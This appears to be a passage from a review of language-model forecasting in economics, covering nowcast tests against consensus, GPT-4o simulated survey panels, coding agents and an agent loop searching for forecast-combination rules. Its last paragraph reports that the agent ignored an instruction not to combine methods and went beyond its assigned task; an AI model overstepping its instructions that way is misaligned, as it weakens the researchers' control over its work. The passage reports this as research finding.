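These tests rule out simple copying but not partial use of published forecasts. A model that started from the consensus and added its own adjustment would pass all three if the adjustment varied enough. The models were told to look for expert consensus, and nobody recorded what they searched for. Zhao and colleagues argue that the Bloomberg consensus is not available on the open web, yet they took it from Investing.com for a later test. GPT-5's explanations of its nowcasts in mid-2026 contained 9,430 citations, of which about 5 percent were to Investing.com and a similar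 site and 62 percent were to official statistical sources.

A model that repeated the consensus exactly would have scored 0, better than three of the four models did.

The explanations also show GPT-5 overriding its own arithmetic, much as company planners override sales software. Zhao and colleagues found 604 explanations that contained both a checkable calculation and a forecast. In 70 percent of them, the forecast differed from the calculated figure. They did not test whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

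### Smaller departures from the consensus

In a second live test, from 9 July to 7 August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three ways: alone, with a financial-analysis plug-in, and as a team in which one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently and a third reconciled the two. They also added a second score that removes unrelated market moves by replacing the actual change in share prices with the change that the released figures would normally cause.

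| Forecaster | Main score | Score on released figures | Average predicted surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | −0.080 | −0.404 | 0.97 |
| Claude with plug-in | −0.055 | −0.297 | 0.80 |
| Team of Claude agents | +0.020 | +0.019 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | −0.118 | −0.267 | 0.81 |
| Time-series formula | −0.611 | −0.853 | 1.60 |

Actual surprises averaged 0.62 standard deviations, so every forecaster except the team departed too far from the consensus. A simple formula shows why this is costly. Let κ be the size of a model's predicted surprises relative to the actual ones, and φ the correlation between the two. The model's squared error relative to the consensus is then

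1 + κ² − 2κφ,

which is below 1 only if κ is positive and less than 2φ. With a correlation of 0.3, a model that predicts surprises of full size (κ = 1) has a squared error 40 percent larger than the consensus's. If it shrinks them to 0.3 of that size, its error is 9 percent smaller. This is the same logic as the shrinkage that makes large VARs usable.

The team may have predicted smaller surprises because it reconciled two estimates. Its lead over Claude alone was statistically significant on the released figures but not on the main score, and both results come from a single month. Each run took about fifteen minutes and made 173 web searches on average. GPT-5 had tied with the consensus in the first test but did clearly worse than the consensus in this one.

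Newer models have since replaced all four that Zhao and colleagues tested. The second test used two of the same models, so neither test measures how well current models forecast.

### A panel of invented forecasters

Surveys are accurate partly because they average the views of many people, so researchers have tried to build a panel from a language model. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 50 rounds of the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters as each of 2,368 fictional people with economic expertise. The prompt included the person's biography, recent data, the ECB's latest policy statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round.

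The table compares the typical errors, in percentage points, of the two panels' median forecasts. Each cell lists GPT-4o's error first and the human panel's second.

| Variable | Current year, 2013–23 | Next year, 2013–23 | Current year, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 |
| Core inflation | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.30 |
| GDP growth | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
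| Unemployment | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.15 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel, but it had the panel's previous answers, and small changes to those answers would have produced errors of similar size.

Having the outcomes in its training text doesn't seem to have helped the model much before 2024. That text must have covered the inflation of 2022, yet the model's errors in forecasting the next year's inflation were almost as large as the experts'. The prompt probably influenced its forecasts more than any memory of the outcomes did.

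Iadisernia and Camassa treated the six rounds from the start of 2024 as free of contamination, because OpenAI gives October 2023 as the model's training cutoff. But they used a version released in November 2024, and OpenAI could have added newer information in later training. The period is also too short to show much. Two of the six rounds took place in 2025, which was not over when the paper appeared. The other four were all forecasts for 2024, so they can be compared with only one complete year. The paper reports differences in this period as significant at the 1 percent level. Six rounds are too few for that, because a forecaster with no advantage would win all six with a probability of 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. The calculation may have counted thousands of nearly identical answers as separate evidence.

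The biographies made almost no difference to accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the survey 100 times per round without them, and the average error differed by only 0.01 points. In an earlier experiment with the US survey, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and colleagues had found that personas improved accuracy, but they based theirs on the survey's actual participants.

The invented forecasters' answers also varied little. For inflation in the current year, their standard deviation was 0.03 points, compared with 0.16 for the human panel. Averaging such similar answers removes little error, so 2,368 copies of one model are little better than one. The narrow spread also doesn't measure how uncertain the forecast is.

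### Agents that build forecasting models

Language models can also help people make their own forecasts. A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 and found that 20 percent had adopted such agents in their work.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has published a system for using these agents in economic analysis. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) describes a set of plain-text files that guide an ordinary coding agent through the work. The agent has a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library, so it does not have to build a VAR from scratch. The BIS has taken a different approach with *BISTRO*, which adapts the architecture of language models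 to forecast many kinds of economic series without a new model for each. Like the transformer that Chib and colleagues trained on simulated economies, *BISTRO* works with numbers instead of text.

Tested components cannot prevent every mistake in a new analysis. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six language models 40 statistical tasks. The models completed 84 percent of the tasks correctly when they only wrote the code, and 97 percent when they could also run and revise it. Running and revising the code eliminated almost all the failures in which a program crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and gave a wrong number, so most of the remaining errors were wrong numbers. In forecasting, a program might make such an error by using revised data instead of the original figures, which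 would make the model look more accurate than it was.

### Whether cheaper model-building improves forecasts

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested whether an AI agent could find a better way to combine 23 economists' forecasts of euro-area growth from the ECB's survey. The benchmark was an equal-weighted average. In 2019 Francis Diebold and Shin had proposed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality, but they had no good rule for choosing its two settings from past data. Shin asked the agent to find such a rule.

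The agent could edit only one file and was not allowed to change the separate program that scored each attempt on forecasts for 2000–2016. It kept changes that improved the score, discarded the rest and logged everything. The agent made 661 attempts across three independent searches. Shin added the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches ended, and scored each final method on them once.

The table shows RMSEs relative to the equal-weighted average. The last row shows results for a method from the 2019 paper that averages the best-performing group of up to six forecasters.

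| Method | 2000–2016 (used in search) | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first search | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Agent's second search | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agent's third search | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Group of up to six | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

All three searches found methods that did much better than the average on the data used to choose them. On later data, the second search's gain fell from 49 to 19 percent, and the third search's method was worse than the average. Making hundreds of attempts increases the risk of choosing a method that did well only by luck. Without the later data, an economist could not have known that the third method was a mistake.

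Two of the three methods still beat the average and the best methods from the 2019 paper. This is direct evidence that an agent can improve a forecasting method, but it is weak because none of the later gains was statistically significant. Shin also points out that the language model may have been trained on information about 2017–2025. Keeping the later data out of the agent's files could not remove that information from the model, so contamination can affect the choice of a method as well as a forecast.

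According to the log, the agent did not always keep to its task. Shin had told it not to combine the 2019 method with others, but had also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The most successful search went well beyond choosing the two settings and produced a method that ranks the forecasters and corrects for bias. That method still needs the economists' own forecasts as input.
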